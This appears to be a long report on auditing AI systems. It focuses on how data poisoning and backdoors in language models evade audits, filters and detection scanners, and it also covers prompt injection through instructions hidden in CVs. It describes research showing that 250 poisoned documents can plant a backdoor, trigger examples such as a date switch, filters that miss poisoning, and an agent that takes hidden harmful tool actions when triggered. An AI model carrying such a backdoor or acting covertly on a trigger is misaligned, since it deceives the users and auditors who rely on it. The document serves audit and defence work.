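HITRUST adds up to 44 AI requirements to one of its ordinary security assessments, so a certified company has had both its general security and its AI security examined. HITRUST considers thirteen threats, including evasion, prompt injection, model extraction and model inversion. Most of the requirements' headings describe controls, such as restricting access to training data, filtering inputs and monitoring outputs. One covers security evaluations such as red-teaming. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the underlying assessment.

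A company can rely on controls that its supplier has already had assessed. HITRUST gives the example of a software vendor that builds on an OpenAI model and would probably want to inherit the controls over the model's training data. Inheriting controls avoids repeating work the vendor couldn't do anyway, but a customer needs to know which controls the auditor checked at the vendor and which it accepted from another assessment.

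Only organisations that provide AI systems can get the certificate. In another of HITRUST's examples, staff at an online job board paste CVs into a chatbot by hand and ask whether each candidate should proceed. The job board isn't eligible because it uses somebody else's AI system and hasn't built one into its own systems. Applicants could still lose out to somebody who hid an instruction to the chatbot in a CV.

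#### The two ISO standards

A company certified under both ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management, has a structure for handling attacks on models. A good security team would include prompt injection in the risk assessment, but neither standard has a test that would reveal its omission. CEN-CENELEC recommends having an AI management system and including AI in the information security management system, but only in an advisory annex.

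### The case for leaving security to specialists

Putting all of this into every ethics or bias audit would be a mistake. Someone who can judge a selection rate or interview an ethics committee usually can't attack a language model competently, and a poorly executed attack produces false reassurance. The field also moves too fast for a general framework revised every few years. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks and defences published between 2021 and July 2024.

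Specialist certification also saves companies from paying several auditors to check the same passwords and logs. HITRUST makes a similar argument for its own product, and adds that existing frameworks, including its own until recently, did not comprehensively address AI threats. HITRUST has a commercial interest in this claim, but ETSI and the UK government also concluded that AI needs its own security requirements.

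A general auditor can accept a security certificate if it covers attacks on models and the system under audit. ForHumanity accepts ISO 27001 alone from vendors, but that certificate doesn't guarantee that anyone considered attacks on models. The auditor should also check that the certificate covers the current model, because a company that replaced its model last month may have a valid certificate but no evidence about the new model.

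Dividing the work between two auditors has a drawback even when both do it well. Vassilev and colleagues warn that making a model more robust against attacks can reduce its accuracy and fairness. If a security auditor finds a weakness and the company retrains its hiring tool to fix it, someone should recalculate the tool's impact ratios.

### When an ethics or privacy audit stands in for a security audit

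Suppose the hiring tool that reads hidden instructions has excellent impact ratios and a complete data protection assessment. The ratios come from past applicants, few of whom tried to manipulate the tool. The privacy auditor has confirmed that the company may lawfully process CVs and deletes them on time. An employer sees that independent auditors have examined the tool for bias and privacy, assumes that "audited" includes security, and skips its own security tests.

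Applicants who cheat can then take interviews from people who don't. If the tool can open other candidates' files, an injected instruction might expose their personal data, despite the employer's favourable privacy audit. The published ratios may also become inaccurate, because they reflect how the tool ranked people before anyone learned to manipulate it. The employer has to pay for any breach on top of the two audits, but much of the harm falls on the applicants, who had no say in which audits to commission.

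Auditors could make this mistake less likely with almost no effort. HITRUST warns in its overview that certified companies still have to deal with AI privacy, ethics and transparency separately. An ethics or privacy auditor could likewise warn that security was not tested, for example by stating that nobody tried to manipulate the model or extract data from it.

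## Data poisoning and why audits miss it

Several of the frameworks described so far mention data poisoning, but an auditor could follow most of them closely and still pass a poisoned model. The usual tests measure how a model handles ordinary inputs, and a careful attacker leaves that behavior unchanged.

### How corrupted data gets in

Developers train a language model in stages, and different people can tamper with each stage. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of public text, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of contributing to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

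In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, to make it a helpful assistant or adapt it to a task. Strangers on the web can't normally poison these examples, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out. But a contractor who writes them can, as can an employee or someone who breaks into the storage.

A company can also download a model that somebody else has poisoned. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool trained such a model further on a few thousand examples of its own. An auditor who read all of those examples would still have seen almost none of the data used to train the tool.

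### General damage and backdoors

The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, attacks that cause errors on specific inputs, and backdoors. Attacks that degrade overall performance are the easiest to catch, since a hiring tool that ranks all applicants inaccurately will do badly on any decent test.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a hiring tool might rank candidates sensibly but give first place to any candidate whose CV mentions a certain made-up rowing club. If no CV in the audit sample mentions the club, the tool will have the same accuracy and impact ratios as it would without the backdoor.

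Researchers use two main numbers to describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model misbehaves, and clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it behaves properly. The attacker wants both to be high. An ordinary audit measures roughly the same thing as clean accuracy, so a model with a well-made backdoor can still get a good result.

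### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, because they train on so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text to plant on the web.

Souly and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

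The backdoor was fairly harmless and made the model write gibberish when its input contained the trigger. The researchers measured the perplexity (how unpredictable text is) of each model's output with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the old 0.1% assumption implied for the largest model. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

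Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data.

These models are small by current standards, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger ones or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This argument is reasonable for developers but less reassuring for audits, since outside auditors often can't inspect either.

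### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which Anthropic planted backdoors in models and failed to remove them with a range of safety training methods.

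*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers poisoned 90 of the 24,500 examples in a fine-tuning set, or 2% of its refusal examples. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost never without it. But the backdoor stopped working after they trained the model further on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers.

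A developer's statement that it did safety training after collecting the data is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary safety training does not reliably clean a model, though methods designed for the purpose can reduce the risk.

### Poisoned medical models

Poisoning can also do harm without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025), a summary on a US government patient safety site, describes a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. In the study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used as training data.

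The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study in which false information made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which scored comparably on three medical benchmarks whether its fine-tuning data were poisoned or clean.

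The benchmarks probably missed the problem because they test general medical knowledge. A model can answer exam questions about kidney disease correctly while repeating a planted falsehood about vaccines. A hospital that requests benchmark scores from a vendor will learn something about the model's general knowledge, but very little about whether anyone has tampered with its training data on a particular topic.

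Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. An auditor could use this method without seeing the training data, but it needs a database of right answers, and no such database exists for ranking job applicants.

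### The odds of hitting a trigger

Suppose a share *p* of possible test inputs contains the trigger, and an auditor picks *n* inputs at random. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them lack it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one input in a million contains the trigger and the auditor runs 10,000 tests, the chance of never setting off the backdoor is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99%.

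| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | About 3 million |

The chance that a random test prompt contains the trigger may well be lower than one in a million. The main model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows more than 100 trillion three-token phrases. If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase that only the attacker uses, random testing is practically useless.

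The formula also holds only if the auditor notices the misbehaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that gave users the same reply with or without the trigger, but when the trigger was present it also used its software tools to take a hidden harmful action. An auditor who read only the replies could trigger this action repeatedly and still mark every test as passed. An auditor who checked the log of the agent's actions would have seen the problem.

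Another assumption is that the share of inputs with the trigger stays the same after the audit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves normally when its input indicates the year 2023 and dangerously when it indicates 2024. If the audit uses only 2023 dates, *p* is zero and no number of tests will find the backdoor, but *p* rises to one when 2024 begins. A tester who thought to change the date would find this backdoor in minutes, so an afternoon spent testing likely triggers can be more useful than a million random tests.

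Microsoft researchers found that backdoors are often "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger or a garbled version of it can also activate them. This makes backdoors easier for an auditor to find. But when Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking phrases on some of their models, most had no effect, so auditors can't rely on approximate triggers to reveal a backdoor.

The same calculation applies to an auditor who reads a random sample of the training data. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long, the largest model in the 250-document experiment would have trained on about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 of them would again have a 99% chance of seeing no poisoned documents.

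### Filters and what gets past them

Software can avoid the sampling problem by reading the whole dataset. LatticeFlow's *Data Poisoning*, the documentation for a commercial test, describes a scan that checks every sample's prompt for odd elements that might be triggers and its answer for signs of harm. A scan like this should catch crude attacks.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) confirmed that simple filters work well on a standard backdoor dataset. A filter based on unusual word frequencies and one using a language model as a judge each caught every poisoned sample.

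The researchers then tested the filters on their own attack, which gives a model a hidden bias toward a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Neither filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples, even when the researchers gave the judge a full description of the attack and its target. The basic filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from a low rate of suspicious samples. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't reliably stop the attack either.

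Testing the finished model helped in some cases. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the poisoned models directly, a judge flagged all of the evaluations as suspicious, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the fondness appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool could barely tell poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

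This attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, and the backdoored ones were half poisoned. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, which it did not in the 250-document experiment. A dishonest data supplier could more realistically carry out the attack than a stranger who controls a few web pages. The researchers didn't test whether people reading the samples would notice a pattern.

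### What ForHumanity's criteria require

ForHumanity calls poisoning and related attacks "data entry point attacks". Its guidance page for auditors, *Data Entry Point Attacks*, quotes three ForHumanity criteria on the subject. Criterion 1155 requires the company to "examine and consider" vulnerabilities and entry points such as data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion. Criterion 92 requires the company to "examine and consider" vulnerabilities in general.

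A company could meet criterion 1155 with the minutes of a meeting at which its staff discussed poisoning and decided to do nothing. The criterion doesn't require the company to inspect the training data or test the model.

Criterion 1308, which covers model inversion and membership inference, is stricter. These attacks reveal information about the training data, and the criterion requires the company to assess the risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it. The difference is probably because ForHumanity approaches these attacks partly through the GDPR, under which it considers breaches of confidentiality the most important. Poisoning mainly damages a model's integrity. A poisoned hiring tool can treat applicants unfairly without revealing anything about them, so a privacy-based approach gives poisoning less weight than it deserves.

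The guidance goes further than the criteria it quotes. It calls for companies to model the threats to their system, put at least one defence in place against each attack they identify, and test the system by having people attack it. It also rejects defences more than 24 months old, which is sensible in a field that changes this quickly.

For data poisoning, the guidance lists three kinds of defence as sufficient, meaning enough to pass the audit:

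- outlier detection, which looks for unusual samples
- regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely
- robust optimization, which aims to make training less sensitive to bad data

Outlier detection is a reasonable defence against poisoned data that looks unusual, but it did little to stop an attack developed by Draganov and colleagues. After they cleaned the data with isolation forest, a well-known outlier detector, the trained model still named the attackers' target as its favourite in 32% to 76% of answers, depending on the target. When they instead removed a tenth of the data at random, the range was 36% to 78%. A company using this detector could pass the poisoning section of an audit with practically no protection against such an attack.

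The guidance lists no sufficient defence against backdoors. It notes an arms race and "no scientific consensus on working defense", which is probably still accurate. But auditors have to give a yes or no answer, and the guidance doesn't explain what should count as a yes.

A companion page to ForHumanity's *Data Entry Point Attacks* has stronger wording. It says that before training, the training data and labels "shall be examined" for poisoning, whatever their source, and the model shall be examined for backdoors. This is the right time to check a model that the company has downloaded, but it is too early to find a backdoor that comes from the company's own data, because that backdoor doesn't exist until the model has been trained on the data.

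### Three ways an audit can fail on poisoning

Some audit frameworks don't name data poisoning as a hazard. The New York hiring criteria are about disparate impact, so an auditor who works only from them has no reason to think about tampering. This gap is easy to fix by adding poisoning to the criteria.

ForHumanity's criterion 1155 shows another failure. It names poisoning but requires only a process. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is somewhat stronger because it calls for measures against poisoning where appropriate, but it doesn't specify a test. A better criterion could require the company to scan all its fine-tuning data and report what the scan flagged and what staff did about it.

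The hardest failure to fix is a requirement the auditor can't check. The draft European standard prEN 18282 has a section on testing resistance to poisoning, but a company that rents its model from a developer usually reaches it through an API, an online connection that accepts prompts and returns answers. The company has neither the training data nor the model's weights to show an auditor. The auditor can only send prompts, with the odds calculated above, or accept the developer's assurances.

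Stricter wording doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. If a framework demanded proof that a rented model was free of backdoors, an honest auditor would have to fail nearly every company, and a less honest one would have a reason to accept a letter from the supplier as proof. HITRUST lets a vendor inherit controls from its supplier, which is more workable if someone has properly examined the supplier.

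### Records of where data came from

An auditor can learn a fair amount without examining the model. Useful records show who supplied each dataset, when the company collected it and who could change it afterwards. If the company also stored a digital fingerprint of each file when staff reviewed it, the auditor can check that the company trained the model on the unaltered file.

Good records also help after an incident. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the company can look up which of its models were trained on that supplier's data.

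A record of where data came from can be accurate even if the data is poisoned. It might correctly show that a page came from a particular website on a particular day, but not that the author wrote it to corrupt a model. Someone would have to judge the content, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review of health systems, describes comprehensive expert screening as impractical and prohibitively expensive because the datasets are so large.

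Records are most useful for fine-tuning data, where there may be a few thousand examples from three or four suppliers. For pretraining data from millions of websites, they mainly rule out tampering after collection.

### Access to the training process

An auditor with the training data and saved versions of the model could run several filters over the data and compare the model's behaviour before and after each training stage. If one supplier looked suspicious, the auditor could ask the company to retrain the model without that supplier's data and see whether the behaviour changed.

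An auditor could realistically repeat a small fine-tuning run, but only the developer could afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model. Comparing the model before and after a training stage can also miss poisoning, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will see the same ordinary behaviour both times.

### Access to the model's internals

Theorists distinguish two levels of access to a finished model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs and observe outputs, and white-box access as having every weight and the training data. In practice, an auditor may well get the weights without the data.

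A tester with access to a model's weights can search for a trigger without guessing. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then scores them by how strongly they affect the model's internal behaviour and how predictable they make its output. This produces a ranked list of possible triggers for the tester to try.

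*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Random testing could not do nearly as well. But the sample of clean models is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

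Microsoft acknowledges the scanner's limits and advises against treating it as a complete solution. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't scan models available only through an API. It works less well on backdoors that produce varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters.

A search can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked similar phrases, such as "deploy", highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor who tried them would have had a clue to the trigger but would not have seen any misbehaviour to report.

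Khilar's method compares the weights of a suspect fine-tuned model with those of the original, without running the suspect model. It uses a few clean fine-tuned models to learn which changes are normal. The word or word fragment it ranked highest was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the models were small, and attackers who knew about the method could defeat it without weakening their backdoor.

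Methods that analyse weights also seem to get worse as models grow. Khilar cites one line of work in which detection of poisoned add-ons to a model fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, says the programme settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction, and warns that some of its techniques may not work on other datasets or kinds of backdoor.

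Another approach is to monitor the model while people use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to flag inputs likely to set off a backdoor, even though the researchers never trained them on the trigger. In experiments with deliberately backdoored models, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. But they can only detect a backdoor when an input contains the trigger, so they are more useful to a company running a system than to an auditor certifying it beforehand.

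### Backdoors that no inspection would find

Theory gives some reason for optimism about defending against outside attackers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples is a way of learning the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and recover the rule, so an attacker can't use poisoning alone to plant a rule that is impossible to work out.

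However, the defender needs the examples. An investigator may have some after an incident, but an auditor examining an apparently healthy model has none. Kaneko acknowledges that full access to a model doesn't by itself provide them and that an attacker can make triggers rare or obscure.

The theory is much less encouraging when the developer is the attacker. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor in some kinds of network so that the weights look almost exactly like those of an honestly trained model, no matter how much computing power an auditor has. The developer can then alter an input drastically and the network will treat it as nearly unchanged, which could, for example, produce a false match in a system that compares images.

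The proof covers networks with a fixed, random first layer and certain limits on the other layers, so it doesn't show that anyone could do this to a commercial chatbot. In the networks it covers, dishonest training differs from honest training only in how the developer generates the first layer's random numbers. An auditor who checked all the training data and every later step would find nothing wrong.

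## Where categories overlap

Even when poisoned data does visible damage, an audit can miss the cause if the damage and the tampering fall under different categories. Overlap between categories is common and can help, since two reviewers may examine the same problem in different ways, but it also lets each assume the other is dealing with it.

### Why categories overlap

Some of the overlap comes from using one word for different risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Risk Repository* that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. A face recognition system could keep every training photo secret and still let the police track people across a city. A test for leaks would not detect the tracking, even though both risks belong under "privacy".

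Frameworks can also use different names for the same risk. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, the leakage of personal data corresponds to "data privacy" in NIST's Generative AI Profile, "revealing personal information in output" in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and confidentiality attacks in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which treats them as a cybersecurity matter. In a company that has to satisfy all three, the privacy and security teams could both run the same test, or each could leave it to the other.

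Many lists also mix hazards with harms. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how a defence against one risk affects others, sorts risks into security, privacy and fairness. It puts poisoning under security and discriminatory behaviour under fairness, and attributes the discrimination to bias in the data or the algorithm. But poisoning is a hazard that can cause discrimination, which is a harm.

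The categories in ForHumanity's list of seven potential risks also overlap. Carrier and colleagues put violations of data privacy rules under legal risk and misuse of data under ethical risk, and give privacy breaches an entry of their own. A hospital's sale of patients' records without permission would fit all three.

Ethics and trust overlap with the other categories because they are aims, and work on bias, privacy and security also serves them. The two also overlap with each other. Carrier and colleagues count a lack of transparency, disclosure or explainability as an ethical risk and name all three as ways to build trust. An auditor who finds that a hospital can't explain its model's decisions could therefore record this under either heading.

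### A triage model with tampered data

In a hypothetical case, an emergency department uses a model to rank arriving patients by urgency. The hospital trained it on old cases that an outside firm had labelled urgent or not urgent. Somebody at the firm changed the labels on many cases where the patient needed an interpreter, so the model learned to rank such patients too low. The attack needs no trigger, because it affects the whole group all the time.

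The hospital's own doctors pick out 1,000 urgent cases for the audit, including 100 patients who needed an interpreter. The model recognises 810 of the other 900 as urgent (90%), but only 60 of the 100 (60%). Overall it recognises 87%, and the hospital requires 85%. (If the hospital had let the firm label the test cases as well, the gap might have disappeared from the results.)

Five reviewers examine the model:

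| Reviewer | What the reviewer records | Whom the reviewer expects to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model misses 40% of urgent patients who need an interpreter and 10% of the rest, probably because the training data has too few of them | Reliability |
| Privacy | The hospital may lawfully use the records, and the model doesn't reveal them; some labels contradict the doctors' notes | Reliability |
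| Reliability | The model meets the hospital's requirement, but does worse on one small group | Bias |
| Trust | Nurses can override the ranking, and often do for patients who need an interpreter | Bias |
| Security | Nobody broke in; all changes to the labels came from authorised accounts at the outside firm | Privacy, which checks contracts with outside firms |

The bias and reliability reviewers have each referred the problem to the other, and everyone else's referrals eventually lead to one of those two. Every entry is accurate except the bias reviewer's guess about the cause.

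Together, the reviewers have nearly all the information they need. The bias reviewer knows which patients the model ranks too low. The privacy reviewer, who checks the data because data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, has noticed labels that contradict the notes. The security reviewer has a log of who changed the labels. Someone with all of this information could check, perhaps in an afternoon, whether most of the contradictory labels came from one account.

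If nobody does, the hospital may choose a remedy that doesn't work. Buying more labelled cases from the same firm could add more false labels. The hospital could also give extra weight to the urgent cases in the affected group, a common fairness method. The model might then mark enough of these patients as urgent to close the gap, but pick the wrong ones, because the false labels would still be in the data.

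This example is invented, but Carrier and colleagues describe a similar problem in real companies. They write that organisations occasionally hire outside specialists to examine ethics and bias in their data, but rarely combine the results with those of other specialists. They blame this partly on unclear accountability across departments. Their account dates from 2021 and relies partly on the experience of ForHumanity's own contributors, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is today.

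### Privacy measures that hurt small groups

Fixing a problem in one category can also create one in another. The best-studied case is differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single record in its training data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

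A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For neural networks, developers usually cap each record's influence on each model update and then add random noise.

The cap and the noise both tend to hurt small groups. A model sees few examples of a small group in each batch of data, so it needs to learn a lot from each one, which the cap prevents. The noise is the same size for everyone and can easily obscure the little the model has learned about the group.

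In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used handwritten digits to show that private training can reduce accuracy more for an underrepresented class. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the 2s alone. With ordinary training, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With private training, which caps each example's influence and adds noise, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s at an ε of about 6.2. The cap alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came after they added noise as well. Private training also reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English.

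Later results are less uniform. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tried private training on six datasets, and it widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Earlier research had suggested that developers could avoid this by choosing training settings specifically for the private model. Doing so narrowed the gap on two of the four datasets and removed the effect of private training altogether on only one.

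An audit's result can also depend on the metric. On a census dataset for predicting income, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. A triage model ranks people, so two competent auditors could use different metrics and disagree about whether private training had made it less fair.

Sometimes a model can be trained for both privacy and fairness with little loss of accuracy. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces results for the same census data in which a neural network trained for both was 82.98% accurate, compared with 84.14% for an ordinary one. A measure of unequal outcomes fell from 0.131 to 0.048, even with a very strict privacy setting (ε = 0.1). But the same combination lowered the accuracy of a simpler kind of model by about nine percentage points.

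In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, published in March, Xu and Chen (2026) study one simple kind of network and derive an upper limit on the error that privacy adds for each group. Other things being equal, the limit is ten times as high for a group that makes up a tenth as much of the data. They also show that the noise added for privacy makes a model easier to fool with adversarial inputs, so one privacy measure can worsen both bias and security. Training first on public data, which some developers hope will solve these problems, doesn't reliably do so when the public data differ a lot from the private data.

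Researchers on medical AI have paid little attention to these effects. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found fairness techniques "almost entirely absent" from the field. Most of the evaluations that compared patients by group divided them in two by a single attribute, so they could miss a problem that affected only, say, older women.

### Fairness measures that affect privacy

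In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) asked whether, conversely, making a model fairer causes it to leak more about its training data. They applied five fairness methods to models trained on six public datasets and a synthetic one, then measured membership inference separately for each group.

Whether leakage rose depended on the kind of model, the fairness method and the size of the group, and some methods reduced it. But small groups consistently leaked more than large ones. Suleymanov and colleagues explain that in a group of *n* people, each record supplies about 1/*n* of what the model learns about the group. Under simplifying assumptions, the trace that an attacker looks for is also proportional to 1/*n*, so it would be ten times as strong in a group of 100 as in a group of 1,000.

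Adding differential privacy reduced the leakage, but accuracy for some groups, often the under-represented ones, fell nearly to the level of random guessing. In the hospital example, patients who need an interpreter could be the most exposed to a leak and also see the largest drop in accuracy when the hospital adds differential privacy.

### Security measures that affect privacy

Developers often defend a model against adversarial inputs by training it to give the same answer when somebody slightly alters a training example. This gives each example more influence over the model, and an attacker may be able to detect that influence. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six such defences and found that all of them made membership inference easier. They used a measure called the attacker's advantage:

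advantage = 2 × (attack accuracy − 50%).

An attacker's advantage is zero if they guess at random and are right half the time, and 20% if they are right 60% of the time. The defences multiplied this advantage by up to 4.5 on a set of face photos, up to 2 on pictures of clothing and up to 3.5 on a standard set of small photos.

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that robust models can be either more or less private than standard ones, depending on the amount of training data and the size of the alterations. There is also some doubt about how much membership inference matters, and even a leak that has grown 4.5 times may still be small. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions,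 and that people who rely on it as a measure may give up accuracy for protection they don't need.

An attacker with full access to a face recognition model can reconstruct the faces it was trained on. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that several recent defences protect faces by making the model easier to fool. Each percentage point reduction in successful reconstructions was accompanied by a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy on adversarial inputs, depending on how strong those inputs were. They then used this link deliberately, training a model to rely on patterns that people can't see. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A privacy reviewer would record the drop in reconstructions as a success, while a security reviewer would record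 the added vulnerability as a failure, and neither would have a reason to mention the other's result.

Researchers disagree about what causes such conflicts. Duddu and colleagues suggest that overfitting and memorisation cause most of them, since a defence that makes a model memorise more of its data also makes the data easier to extract. But Torp and colleagues trained models to memorise faces with randomly shuffled names, and the reconstruction attack failed on these models. Both could be right, because Duddu and colleagues cover many attacks and Torp and colleagues only one. For now, auditors have to test each defence to find out whether it has side effects.

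### What overlap does to scores

If an audit adds up scores from several categories, overlap gives some problems more weight than anyone intended. An audit might deduct two points for the triage gap under each of bias, ethics and trust, for a total of six, but only two for letting somebody steal the model, which counts only under security. Fixing the gap first may well be right, but the six-point total is a bad reason to do so because it counts the same gap three times.

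A good result can also be counted more than once. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider it an advantage of their taxonomy that one test for leaked personal data provides evidence for seven outside frameworks. This saves work, but a customer who sees seven ticks in a vendor's brochure may assume there were seven tests.

Averages can hide failures, as they would have with Eticas's leak rates. If the reviewers gave the triage model 3 out of 10 for bias and 9 for each of the other four categories, the average would still be 7.8.

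Grading by the worst result, as Eticas does, largely avoids both problems, since recording a failure twice doesn't make the worst result any worse. Eticas also adjusts for the number of risks that are a concern, which could still cause some double counting.

### The case for overlap

Removing all overlap would be a mistake. At the hospital, the reliability reviewer passed the model, and the bias reviewer found the problem by measuring almost the same thing for each group. If the framework had assigned accuracy to reliability alone, the audit might have reported only the 87%.

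A defence from one category can also help in another. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model while training it to classify sentences as positive or negative. They then repeated the training with differential privacy (ε = 1) to test whether a privacy measure would stop the backdoor.

| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, private training |
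|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned records, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about six percentage points. It had almost no effect when there were 3,367 poisoned records. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so it offers less protection when many records push the model in the same direction. It would probably not help the hospital, where somebody changed many labels, and it could make the model even less accurate for the patients who need an interpreter.

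### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to give each hazard a single owner, who has to follow it up no matter who finds it. This would address the unclear accountability that Carrier and colleagues complain about. However, somebody has to recognise the hazard before they can tell who owns it. Data poisoning would presumably belong to the hospital's head of security, but nobody there knows that it has happened.

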